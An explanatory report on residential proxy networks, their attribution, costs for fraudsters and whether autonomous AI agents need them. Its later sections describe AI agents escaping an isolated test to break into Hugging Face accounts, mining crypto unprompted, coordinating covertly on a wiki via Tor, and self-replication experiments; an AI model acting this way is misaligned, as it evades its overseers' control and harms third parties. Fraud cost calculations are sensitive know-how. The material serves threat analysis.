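Payment records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on the route the traffic took. They can connect an account to a bank card or a cryptocurrency wallet even if the logged IP addresses don't reveal the sender. But the person who paid may not be the person who sent the traffic, and a fraudster may have paid with someone else's card.

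### What seized servers can restore

When the police seize a gateway, they no longer need the operator's cooperation to trace a customer. In an invented case, a website's log shows that someone opened an account from an Ohio IP address at 14:03:07, and the gateway's log shows that customer 4417 was using that address from 14:01 to 14:09. The customer database lists an email address and a payment, so the police can ask the email provider and the payment company who the customer is. They can also link those details to every other visit recorded under that customer number in the surviving logs.

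The 911 S5 indictment describes a similar case, in which prosecutors connected a customer who paid in Bitcoin to a laptop in Texas. They don't explain how, but the detail suggests that they had access to 911's records. Customers who relied on 911's claim that an intruder had destroyed its data may have been mistaken.

Whether police can trace a proxy network's customers depends partly on what they seize. In the SocksEscort case, agents had warrants for both domains and servers, according to Hoodline's *DOJ, FBI Disrupt SocksEscort Router Proxy Network* (2026). Seizing a domain doesn't in itself give police old logs, while a server may hold months of them, or only the last few hours if the operator deletes them regularly. There seems to be no public count of how many proxy customers police have identified from servers seized in 2026, so it is hard to say how often this works.

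### Is proxied traffic "unattributable"?

Analysts can sometimes link traffic through these networks to the groups behind it. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that in one week of January 2026, Google saw more than 550 of the threat groups it tracks use IPIDEA's exit nodes, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. In one week of June, Google saw 316 "threat clusters" use suspected NetNut exit nodes. A threat cluster is a set of incidents that analysts believe are connected, even if they don't know who is responsible.

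Google hasn't published how it matched each group to the traffic. Analysts normally recognise a group by things a proxy doesn't change, such as its malware, its choice of targets, the servers it uses and the accounts it has broken into. If an intruder uses the same unusual program against two companies, switching to a new IP address for the second attack won't hide the link between them.

Google calls the exit nodes "suspected" because rival services often sell access to the same homes, so a group seen on a NetNut address may have bought access elsewhere. The two figures aren't evidence of a decline, because they cover different networks and Google describes one as groups and the other as clusters. Most importantly, both counts include only the activity that Google recognised, and nobody can calculate a success rate from the 550 groups without knowing how much it missed.

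Recognising a group is also much easier than identifying a person. An analyst may be confident that the same group carried out two attacks without knowing its country, or may know the country but none of its members' names. Knowing that the same group is responsible helps a company defend itself a great deal, but a government considering sanctions needs to know the country. The gateway's records matter most to a prosecutor, who needs a name and evidence that will stand up in court.

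Residential proxies best conceal someone with no history. Analysts can compare evidence across a group's hundred intrusions, but they have almost nothing to compare when a person opens one fraudulent account and never returns. Attributing proxied traffic is difficult but not impossible, and the difficulty depends on what other evidence the user leaves behind.

### Relay networks for state hackers

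State-backed hackers also hide behind other people's routers, often through networks built for the purpose. In April 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from nine other countries described the networks used by China-linked hackers in *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices*. The NCSC believes that most hacking groups with links to China now use these networks, which security firms call operational relay box (ORB) networks.

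Some networks of hijacked devices route traffic through a longer chain than the usual residential proxy. A hacker connects to an entry point, typically a rented server, and the traffic then passes through several hijacked devices before leaving from one in the target's region. An investigator who examines the last device will find the address of another victim's router instead of a gateway's. Most of the devices are home or small-office routers, and many are so old that their manufacturers no longer issue security updates.

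These networks can be much smaller than commercial ones. LapDogs had just over 1,000 devices when the security firm SecurityScorecard described it in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese “LapDogs” ORB Network Targets US and Asia*. Spies who want to enter a few dozen organisations don't need the millions of addresses that suit a company collecting web pages. Raptor Train, a much larger network of the same kind, had infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024.

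Several hacking groups can share one network, so a connection's address is weaker evidence of who is attacking. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, believes that the group maintaining LapDogs builds relay networks for others to use in their attacks, so it tracks the builders separately from the attackers. NCSC adds that some of these networks also have legitimate customers, which makes it even harder to attribute any one connection to a spy.

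The addresses also change often. Computer Weekly reports that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that an address may stay in such a network for as little as 31 days. Chinese contractors appear to compete on how much of their network they replace each month. If a contractor replaces its devices this quickly, a blocklist based on last quarter's intrusions would be mostly out of date.

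Even so, investigators have traced one of the largest networks, Raptor Train, to a Chinese company. The NCSC says that Integrity Technology Group controlled and managed the network. The FBI also holds the company responsible for intrusions that security researchers had attributed to a group they call Flax Typhoon. By these accounts, the company both ran the network and used it. With LapDogs, investigators who found the builders would still have to work out which customer carried out a particular attack.

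The NCSC advises organisations at the highest risk to track each relay network as a threat in its own right. A power company, for example, can then respond to a connection from a known network without waiting to learn which group is using it. The NCSC advises most organisations to learn what their normal connections look like, use continuously updated address lists and require a second proof of identity for remote access. Requiring a second proof works whether or not anyone recognises the address.

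## What does an anonymous customer need to rent compute or open accounts, and what does it cost?

An anonymous customer usually needs a phone number or a way to pay, as well as a household internet connection. A social network may text a code to the phone, and a company that rents out servers wants a reliable way to charge for them. The connection is one of the cheapest items for a single sign-up, at roughly 4 cents, but it becomes a large expense for customers who send a lot of traffic through proxies or need to keep one IP address for months.

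### What a service checks

A service can check a visitor's network address before the visitor types anything. It may consider the type of address, any record of proxy use, and whether the address is stable or keeps moving between countries, as Ladar explains in *Fraud-as-a-Service in the AI Age*. Payment companies also look for a mismatch between the address and the customer's country, or for two logins too far apart for the customer to have travelled between them in time, according to IPinfo's *The Fraud Signal Everyone Knows but Few Use*.

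The service may then ask the visitor to confirm an email address, enter a code from a text message, provide a payment card or photograph an identity document. In the background, it can record the browser's language, time zone, screen size and other settings, which together help it recognise a device that has opened accounts before. After sign-up, the service may still suspend the account if a payment fails, someone complains about spam or usage suddenly jumps.

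| Check | Large cloud companies | Smaller compute sellers | Ordinary websites | Does a household address help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Common | Varies | Common | Yes |
| Email | Nearly always | Nearly always | Nearly always | No |
| Phone | Common | Less common | Common on large platforms | Not with receiving the code |
| Payment method | Nearly always | Nearly always, sometimes cryptocurrency | Only for purchases | Sometimes, if it matches the billing address |
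| Identity document | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rare outside finance and age checks | No |
| Browser and device | Common | Varies | Common | Only by matching the device's apparent location |
| Later monitoring | Common | Varies | Common | With logins, but not with complaints or unpaid bills |

Companies keep their fraud rules private, and there seems to be no systematic survey of them, so the table is only a rough guide.

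A household IP address probably matters least at cloud companies. Their customers often connect from offices, company VPNs or other servers, so a data-centre address isn't unusual. These companies often bill after use, so they care more about whether the customer will pay. The security firm Flare describes criminals who rent servers with stolen cards or cryptocurrency, which suggests that some sellers don't verify who is paying. Once a rented server starts attacking other machines, the complaints go to the company that owns it, whatever address the customer signed up from.

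Some customers avoid the checks by buying an account that someone else has opened. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a report on account sellers, found advertisements for cloud accounts, for advertising accounts that platforms already trust, and for Chinese accounts that had apparently passed a national identity check. One seller's advertising accounts cost between £5 and €300. The buyer still risks losing the account if the new activity doesn't match the old.

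### US rules on identity checks for cloud customers

US cloud companies do not yet have to check customers' identities the way banks do. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would require such checks from US companies that rent out computing infrastructure and from foreign firms that resell it. Crowell's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* explains that these companies would have to keep track of all their customers' identities and verify those of foreign customers. They would also have to report certain transactions involving large AI models that someone could use for cyberattacks.

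Public comments on the Commerce Department's proposed rule closed in April 2024, and it remains a proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as not enacted in March 2025, and VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* still described the final rule as unpublished in 2026. Companies would have a year to comply after the final rule is published. The proposal implements executive orders from 2021 and 2023, and President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

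The Bureau has gone further with hardware, making customer identity checks a condition of export licences for advanced AI chips by January 2026, according to VOVE ID, which sells identity checks. These conditions concern who receives the chips, so someone who rents an ordinary server from an American company may never encounter them.

The proposed cloud rule would also apply to some proxy operators. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the rule's definition of infrastructure includes proxy services. An American operator would therefore have to identify its foreign customers, but a Chinese operator such as IPIDEA's would not, unless it resold an American company's service.

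A provider also has to decide which customers are foreign before it knows who they are, which is difficult in practice because a customer who claims to live in Ohio and connects from a house in Ohio looks American. A household address could therefore help someone avoid verification, depending on what evidence of residence a final rule accepted.

### Phone numbers

Phone numbers have the best price data of any input. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what vendors charge to receive a verification text for a customer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the study behind the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

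The average price of a phone verification in the year to July 2025 was 8 cents in Russia, 10 cents in Britain and 26 cents in the United States, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Australia and Japan to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Prices also depend on the platform, with worldwide averages of 12 cents for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp. WhatsApp users can see each other's numbers, so someone who wants to pass as local needs a local number. A Facebook account registered in one country can be used in another, and most people won't notice.

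Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, calls the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies* (2025). That is fair for many platforms, but a low price doesn't guarantee that verification will succeed or that the platform won't close the account the next day. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Many platforms reject numbers that belong to business phone services instead of ordinary carriers. At the US average of 26 cents per attempt, with no refunds, a successful verification would cost about $1.24 from the first vendor and 29 cents from the second.

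The phone numbers come from SIM farms, which are racks of equipment that hold thousands of SIM cards. In October 2025, European authorities dismantled one based in Latvia in an operation codenamed SIMCARTEL. They arrested seven people and seized 1,200 devices and 40,000 SIM cards, according to Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025). The service offered phone numbers from more than 80 countries, and Ladar puts the number of fake accounts it helped open at 49 million.

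That is about 1,225 accounts for each SIM card seized. A single card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, but an average this high suggests the operators also replaced their cards over time. Eurojust doesn't explain how investigators counted the accounts.

The known losses were small compared with the number of accounts. Ladar reports about 3,200 fraud cases in Austria and Latvia with combined losses of €4.9 million, or about 10 euro cents per account. Losses in other countries would raise this figure, but most accounts probably earned very little, so the business would work only if they were very cheap to open.

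Some SIM farms also act as proxies by relaying web traffic over mobile networks. The same equipment can therefore supply both the phone number and the network address without a hacked home device.

### Household traffic

The median price of residential proxies in 2026 is $3.75 per gigabyte, according to Proxyway, but prices vary widely. AIMultiple's *Proxy Pricing* lists prices from $1 to $8 per gigabyte for small purchases. The most expensive seller charges about $3.30 per gigabyte to customers who buy ten terabytes, and botnet sellers charge far less.

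Plisio reports that the median price per gigabyte fell 53% in a year to about $4 in 2025, which implies about $8.50 in 2024. Relaying 20 megabytes at the median price cost about 17 cents in 2024 and 7.5 cents in 2026.

Fraudsters used residential IP addresses more often as prices fell. Socure's *Fraud Insights Report* (2026) found that the share of fraud traffic from these addresses rose from about 65% in November 2023 to over 80% in August 2025. Socure, which sells fraud detection, treats this as growth in residential proxies, although the share would also include fraudsters using their own home connections. The report doesn't test whether lower prices caused the increase.

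No comparable index exists for payment methods or identity documents, so any estimate of an account's full cost must rely partly on assumptions.

### The cost of one account

Let C be the total cost of opening and keeping one account:

C = network + phone + payment + identity + labour

Payment here means the cost of arranging a way to pay, not the price of whatever the customer buys. Email addresses are usually free, so the formula leaves them out. The network share, s, is the part of the total that goes on the connection:

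s = network / C

The larger this share, the more a customer would notice a change in proxy prices. If proxy prices doubled and nothing else changed, the total cost would rise by s. With a share of 10%, each account would cost 10% more.

Suppose a sign-up uses 20 megabytes at $2 per gigabyte, so the network cost is 4 cents. If the account also needs an American phone verification at 26 cents and 5 cents' worth of labour, the total cost is 35 cents, and the network's share is about 11%. With a Japanese number at $4.93, the total is $5.02 and the network's share is less than 1%. With a British number at 10 cents, the share is 21%.

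An identity check has an even larger effect. If the website with the American phone verification also required a document that cost $5 to supply, C would be $5.35 and the network share would again be below 1%.

### Three kinds of customer

The next table applies the formula to a customer who rents one server for six months, a customer who opens 10,000 free accounts, and a service that needs the same address for a year. The phone price is the Cambridge average for the United States. The other figures are assumptions chosen to show how the share changes.

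| Cost | One server, six months | Each of 10,000 free accounts | One steady address, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | $1.00 | $0.04 | $60.00 |
| Phone | $0.26 | $0.26 | $0.26 |
| Payment | $5.00 | $0 | $5.00 |
| Identity | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Labour | $15.00 | $0.05 | $15.00 |
| **Total (C)** | **$21.26** | **$0.35** | **$80.26** |
| **Network share (s)** | **5%** | **11%** | **75%** |

A customer renting one server uses half a gigabyte of proxy traffic to sign up and manage it, so doubling proxy prices would add one dollar. The table leaves out rent. At $20 a month, rent comes to $120 over the six months, and the proxy makes up less than 1% of the total. A server with a powerful AI chip at $2 an hour would rent for about $1,460 a month, making the proxy cost too small to affect any decision. The server also has its own data-centre address, so its traffic doesn't need to go through a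 home connection unless the customer wants to reach websites that block such addresses.

Opening 10,000 free accounts costs $3,500, including $400 for network access. If each account then uses 200 megabytes a month for three months, the network cost rises from 4 cents to $1.24 per account, and the network's share of the total cost, s, rises from 11% to 80%.

Text requires much less traffic. Socure's *What Fake Accounts Are Really Costing AI Platforms* describes operators who spread their activity across thousands of accounts to get around limits on AI services. It notes that Anthropic has described fraudulent accounts and proxies being used for distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. If one question and answer takes 20 kilobytes, a million take 20 gigabytes, which would cost $40 to relay at $2 per gigabyte.

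Large campaigns can also have costs that a single account doesn't. According to Socure's *Fraud Insights Report*, one group of fraudsters bought 340 web domains in May 2025, which gave them unique email addresses for 24,148 identities. They submitted 35,894 fraudulent applications the next month. At an assumed $10 per domain, each email address cost about 14 cents, more than three times the 4 cents for a sign-up's traffic. Reusing a phone number or email address saves money but makes the applications easier to link. Socure connected one fake phone number to 987 applications in one month.

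Someone who runs an online shop or an automated service under a false identity may need to log in from the same address for a year. An ordinary exit node is a poor choice because its owner can switch it off and sessions usually last two hours at most. Such customers can instead rent static ISP proxies. These addresses are registered to an internet provider but usually run on a server in a data centre, so they stay online overnight. Parr (2026) explains in *How Static ISP Proxies Make Fraud Harder to Detect* that they make traffic look like that of a consistent household user.

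The $60 in the table assumes a price of $5 a month, regardless of traffic. Sellers have trouble finding good addresses of this kind. Proxyway reports that AT&T and other major internet providers have stopped leasing out their addresses, and that databases sometimes label the available ones as belonging to hosting companies.

A real home line costs far more. Krebs on Security (2025) quoted a person who said a proxy company paid them $250 a month to keep its devices in their home, and also paid for a separate internet line for each device. If there were two devices and each line cost $50, the company would pay $175 a month per address, or $2,100 a year. It could split that cost among several customers, but a customer who wanted sole use of the address would spend almost the entire budget on the network.

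Doubling the network price would therefore raise the cost by 5% for the server, 11% for each free account and 75% for the steady address. The steady address, however, comes from a static ISP proxy, which doesn't depend on hacked television boxes.

Whether a cost deters customers also depends on what they earn. Trend Micro's *How Residential Proxies and CAPTCHA-Solving Services Become Agents of Abuse* describes people who used bots to book appointments with Israeli government services and sold each one for more than $100, so an extra 4 cents per booking would not have discouraged them.

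### Why the price per gigabyte can mislead

Residential proxy traffic sold at the same price per gigabyte can differ greatly in value because some household addresses already have a bad reputation. In July 2026, Flare's researchers analysed 2,889 posts in 545 underground threads, according to a summary by the cloud security company Aviatrix. BleepingComputer, a security news site, published an article on the work called *Inside the Search for "Clean" Residential Proxies for Carding* (carding is fraud with stolen card details).

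Flare found that criminals no longer consider a residential IP address enough on its own. They combine it with a convincing browser profile and imitate an ordinary customer's behaviour, and a secondary market has developed for addresses with clean histories. Synthient has also observed growing demand for clean addresses. But forum posts are weak evidence about prices, since some may be sellers' advertisements, and the summary doesn't include the prices buyers paid or evidence that clean addresses worked better.

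A customer might pay extra for clean addresses because failed sign-ups waste money. Suppose half of sign-ups succeed with ordinary addresses, and each failure wastes the full 35 cents spent on the attempt. Each working account then costs 70 cents. If clean addresses raised the success rate to 80%, the customer could spend up to 56 cents per attempt (0.8 × $0.70) without paying more per account. The phone and labour cost 31 cents of that, which leaves 25 cents for the network, more than six times the original 4 cents.

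The incentive to pay for a better address is much stronger when the other inputs are expensive. With the $5 identity document, each attempt costs $5.35, and each working account costs $10.70 at the 50% success rate. If a better address raised the success rate to 80%, the customer could spend $3.25 per attempt on the network, about 81 times the original price, and still break even. The address can therefore be important even when the network is a small share of the total cost, and a customer may be willing to pay many times more for a better one.

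These success rates are invented, and there seem to be no published figures that compare clean and ordinary addresses in this way. Anton Dek, the other leader of the Cambridge study, says that some platforms may ban an IP address after a failed registration. If a cheap phone number causes the failure, the customer can also lose the use of an expensive address on that platform.

It is also hard to get exclusive use of a clean address. Flare's *Illicit Proxy Market in Canada in 2021* found that sellers may offer the same address several times. One customer's spam could then spoil another customer's sign-up. Proxyway notes that small buyers often check reputation scores, but doubts the scores are reliable. One seller's review page was full of complaints from customers whose addresses had scored badly.

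New clean addresses appear all the time. According to Silent Push's *How Peer2Profit and Astroproxy Turn Your Bandwidth Into Someone Else's Product*, a home with no record of abuse can become an exit node within an hour. A customer may therefore find a clean address easily for one sign-up but have trouble keeping it clean for a year.

Buyers may not get the kind of address they paid for. The bot detection company Castle bought proxies marketed as residential and found many of the addresses concentrated in 1,421 blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses each, whereas the addresses of real homes are more scattered. Castle concludes in *Episode 3 bought the wrong proxies again did an unboxing anyway* that these were probably ISP proxies in data centres. Some customers might prefer them for their stability, but a price survey that counted them as household connections would be comparing different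 products.

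## Do autonomous AI agents need these networks, and have they used them?

Some AI companies already collect web data through residential proxies, and some criminals combine AI tools with other people's home internet connections. There are no known confirmed cases of an AI agent obtaining residential proxies by itself. An agent that had escaped its operator's control could find them useful for some purposes, but its most urgent need would be a computer to run on, which proxies probably wouldn't help it get.

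### Who decides to use the proxy

AI companies use bots to collect newly published web pages for training models. iTnews reports that websites responded by blocking the addresses of known companies and data centres, which pushed some AI companies towards residential proxies. Olostep, an American company that sells web crawling to AI companies, also offers app makers a proxy SDK called Mellowtel. Users often get no clear explanation of what the SDK is for.

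AI agents add to this demand because they read web pages as they work, for example when an assistant compares flights for its user. A $3.6 billion group that owns five large scraping brands says agents have quadrupled demand (Amir, 2026, *Five of the web's biggest data-scraping brands*). The group profits from this demand, and four times as much scraping doesn't necessarily require four times as many household addresses. A company's staff or suppliers choose the proxy and pay for it, even if software sends every request.

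Criminals and spies who use AI tools also make this choice themselves. North Korean operatives used generative AI to get remote jobs at more than 320 companies and to do most of the work. They needed people in the United States to run "laptop farms", rooms full of company laptops that made the operatives appear to be working from America. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state. People directed the campaign, and AI agents carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets.

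| Source of the traffic | Who chooses the proxy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI company collecting web data | Its staff or suppliers | Documented |
| Criminal using AI tools | The criminal | Documented |
| Agent acting without a person's direction | The agent | Forecast only |

### Why an uncontrolled agent would need outside resources

An agent runs on a computer that somebody else owns and can switch off. To keep running against the owner's wishes, it would need a copy of its model on another machine, money to pay for that machine, and accounts for renting it and earning the money.

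METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described this threat in 2024 as "rogue replication". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) credits METR with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. AI companies have since given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic initially listed it among the capabilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, downgraded it in 2024 and removed it from that list in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer delays a model's release.

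*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) explains how an agent might support itself. It would earn money online, receive it in a cryptocurrency wallet it controlled, and spend it on computing, storage and fees. Once it had saved enough, it would rent another machine and start a copy of itself there. The agent would need cryptocurrency because it is not a legal person and would struggle to open a bank account. Some sellers of AI and cloud services already accept cryptocurrency.

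The first obstacle would be getting the model's files. A commercial model's files are stored on its developer's servers, and an agent that uses the model normally can't copy them. An agent built on an open-weight model doesn't have this problem, because anyone can download the files.

The agent would also need powerful hardware. In March 2026, a group of security researchers estimated that the first agents able to carry out long hacking campaigns alone would need tens to hundreds of high-end AI chips to run. At $2 an hour per chip, 50 chips would cost about $73,000 a month.

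### The easiest routes to compute

The same researchers think the easiest ways for an agent to get compute would be through markets that accept cryptocurrency or with stolen logins for ordinary cloud accounts. Both routes avoid most of the checks that large cloud companies make on new customers. Stolen accounts might suit an agent that was good at hacking, since it wouldn't have to make a payment that investigators could trace.

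Both routes also have limits. One seller that takes cryptocurrency claimed to have only hundreds of high-end chips for rent. If usage on a stolen cloud account suddenly jumps, the cloud company may notice and can then shut the account down.

A household address would be of little use on a market that takes cryptocurrency without identity checks, because the sellers there have no obvious reason to care where a customer connects from. It could be somewhat more useful with a stolen cloud account, since a login from near the real owner might look less suspicious, although many cloud customers connect from data-centre addresses anyway.

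Proxies would also add little to the costs of an agent with a large computing bill. If the agent with 50 chips relayed 100 gigabytes a month at the median price of $3.75 per gigabyte, it would pay $375, or about 0.5% of what it spent on chips. The same traffic would add about a quarter to the costs of an agent that ran on one chip for $1,460 a month.

A shortage of household addresses would restrict how an agent could make money more than where it could run. Many shops, social networks and banks are harder to use from a rented server, whether the agent is doing honest freelance work or committing fraud. The agent could also use relays to hide the location of its main machines, since anyone who found them could ask the hosting company to switch them off.

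### Can agents pass the account checks?

Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, the best-known early test of AI self-replication, in April 2025. It splits replication into skills such as obtaining resources, copying a model's files and setting up the model on a new machine. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 groups of tasks.

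Models could rent and start machines from cloud companies but failed the companies' identity checks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on AI and cryptocurrency, also lists identity verification as a particular difficulty. Counting one success in ten tries is reasonable for tasks that an agent can easily repeat, but it would be too generous for an identity check, where one rejected document may close the account.

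These results are now old. The UK AI Security Institute found that success on self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though it saw no model attempt replication spontaneously. An agent may also not need to pass an identity check itself, because it could pay a person to do it or buy an account that someone else had already verified, like those DomainTools found on sale. The 2025 failures are therefore weak evidence that identity checks would stop an agent with money today.

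### The May 2026 self-replication experiment

Newer research has focused on whether AI agents can hack into other machines and copy themselves. In a test by Pan and colleagues, an open-weight model copied itself in 70% of runs, but the researchers had given it access to the target machine. A later test by Air and colleagues required the agent to break in first.

Air and colleagues ran the agent and its target in separate compartments on the same powerful server. They told the agent to break into the target and copy an AI model onto it, and gave the agent no help along the way. The target was a web application with one easy-to-exploit security flaw and no other defences. They counted a run as a success if the copied model answered requests.

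| Model controlling the agent | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's files because they had no access to their own. The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs and produced a working copy in only 7% of all runs.

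Some of the copies then attacked other machines. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B received a single instruction and spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers had prepared all four machines.

In the laboratory version, the larger Qwen3.5 model's success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third. With one attempt at each step, all three would succeed about one time in a thousand (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). An agent that could keep trying would succeed much more often.

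Unlike home devices, the target machines had AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The smallest model that succeeded has 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. A router or cheap television box can't hold a model of that size, so an agent could use such a device only as an exit node.

Gaming computers are a partial exception, because a good graphics card can run a compressed version of a model this size. Running an agent across thousands of them would still be difficult, since their hardware varies and home connections are slow and unreliable.

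Air and colleagues tested whether models could replicate when told to, not whether they would do so unprompted. They cite an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. Those models already had access to a cluster of machines.

### How far away is a self-sustaining agent?

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. It finds that neither the experiments by Pan and colleagues nor those by Black and colleagues showed an agent sustaining itself against realistic obstacles, such as having to acquire resources and avoid detection. The same objection applies to the May experiment, in which the researchers supplied the machines and nobody tried to stop the agent.

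But the review's conclusion is based on two studies from 2025, so it probably understates what current models can do. In the May experiment, Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart.

The security researchers who estimated the hardware needs in March also roughly forecast that agents able to run month-long hacking campaigns on their own might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They assumed that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need, would keep doubling every seven or eight months.

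Progress has since been faster. In November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that this length had reached up to 27 hours and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would reach the March forecast's target of about 192 working hours, which is 2.8 doublings away, in about ten months, in autumn 2027. This projection applies only to tasks like METR's, which are largely software, and agents may take longer to learn to keep an account open while a fraud team tries to close it.

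### What agents did in 2026

At least one AI agent has already tried to acquire resources without permission. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes ROME, an agent that a research team affiliated with Alibaba was building. During training, it tried to mine cryptocurrency without being told to and set off the team's security alarms. It presumably used the team's own machines, in which case it needed no outside account.

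The most serious case came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to complete a test of their hacking skills, which OpenAI was running in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. They used publicly exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services and relayed outgoing traffic through one of them, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). OpenAI says an agent relayed traffic through an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public.

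collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published in September, describes what was probably a separate group of agents. They identified themselves as OpenAI's and left about 18,000 posts, most of them on a little-used German-language wiki, to share answers to their tasks. These agents used Tor and addresses belonging to the cloud companies Amazon Web Services and DigitalOcean. They also seem to have obtained disposable email addresses.

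These agents got online through public accounts, open applications, Tor and cloud addresses, without needing a hijacked home device. They appear to have used whatever was free and easy to reach. Hugging Face and similar services are built for programmers, who often connect from servers, so a household address would have helped little there. The agents were also working on short tasks set by their developer. An agent that had to pay for its own computing for months might choose differently.

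The lack of a confirmed case involving residential proxies is fairly good evidence that agents didn't use them in the incidents developers have investigated, because developers can read their own agents' logs. It is much weaker evidence about agents that nobody has noticed, because the operator of a website that receives proxied traffic can't tell whether a person or an agent arranged the connection.

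A residential IP address wouldn't have stopped the Hugging Face attack from being traced to OpenAI either. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored in someone else's account. Hugging Face had already come across the same account, and had replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation.

### How an agent's costs differ from a human criminal's

A careful criminal wouldn't commit fraud from home, so they would have to get an anonymous connection from somewhere else, just as an AI agent would. The home internet connection that a human criminal usually has, and an agent lacks, is mainly an advantage for ordinary business, such as opening an account in the criminal's real name.

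Having no legal identity is a bigger disadvantage for an agent. A criminal can show a passport, sign a lease or open a bank account, though this makes arrest more likely. An agent would have to use someone else's identity, forge one or pay a person to help. That person could steal the agent's money or go to the police.

An agent could get and keep an account for less than a person could because its labour is cheaper. In the example of a customer who rents one server for six months, the account was assumed to cost $21.26 to get and keep, including $15 for labour and $1 for the network. If an agent did the same work for 50 cents, the total would fall to $6.76. The network's share would rise from 5% to 15%, but doubling proxy prices would still add only $1.

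If the agent also had to spend $20 on an identity because it had none of its own, the total would be $26.76 and the network's share would fall below 4%. An agent could therefore be more or less sensitive to proxy prices than a person, depending mostly on whether the service checks identity.

Because an agent's labour is cheap, a failed sign-up would also waste less money. A failed attempt might take a person ten minutes but an agent only a little computing time, though both lose what they spent on the phone number and the traffic. An agent might therefore use cheap addresses that fail often, at least on websites where a failed attempt doesn't waste anything expensive.

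An agent that was good at hacking might take over home devices itself instead of renting connections. Human criminals already do this, so the agent's main advantage would be cheaper skilled labour. For a small amount of traffic, renting would still be simpler, because an agent with its own botnet would have to find vulnerable devices, maintain servers to control them and replace the ones it lost. In return, no proxy operator would have a record of its account or payments.

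The May experiment and the Hugging Face attack show that agents can break into servers, but nobody has documented an agent building its own network of home devices. Better-secured routers would force an agent that tried to build one to find another flaw or another device, but they would affect an agent that rented its connections only if the proxy operator ran short of devices or raised its prices.

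## Which part of the supply would hardening home equipment remove?

Hardening would mainly remove exit nodes that intruders create by breaking into a device, such as a router with an old security flaw. It would do little about a television box whose manufacturer installed the proxy code, or an app whose user pressed "accept", because these devices are working as their makers or owners set them up. Each way of enrolling devices therefore needs its own measure, and different people have to act.

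| Route | Measure | Who must act | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked routers | Secure default settings and automatic updates | Router makers, and internet providers that supply routers | Models that still get updates | Old models without updates |
| Boxes infected before sale | Certification, import controls and checks by retailers | Google, governments, importers and shops | New boxes sold through ordinary shops | Boxes already in homes, and malware that arrives after testing |
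| Proxy SDKs in apps | App-store rules | Google, LG, Samsung and other store owners | Apps in their own stores | Apps from elsewhere, including many Windows programs |
| Paid sharing | Clear disclosure before the owner signs up | Makers of the sharing apps, and consumer regulators | Owners who would refuse if they understood | Owners who understand and agree, and malware that installs the same apps |

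Hardening home equipment can remove an exit node without removing the household's address from the market. Suppose 300 homes have a hacked router, and 100 of them also have an infected television box. Securing every router would remove 300 exit nodes but only 200 addresses, because proxy companies could still route traffic through the television boxes in the other 100 homes.

### How much of the supply depends on break-ins?

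IST writes that very few devices in residential proxy networks carry malware and that most run seemingly normal software or browser extensions. Santos studied networks he chose for their weak customer checks and matched about a fifth of their exit nodes to addresses with malware infections. IST gives no figure, and the two may define malware differently. IST also mentions devices from major retailers that join a proxy network as soon as the owner plugs them in, and some researchers would call the code on those devices malware.

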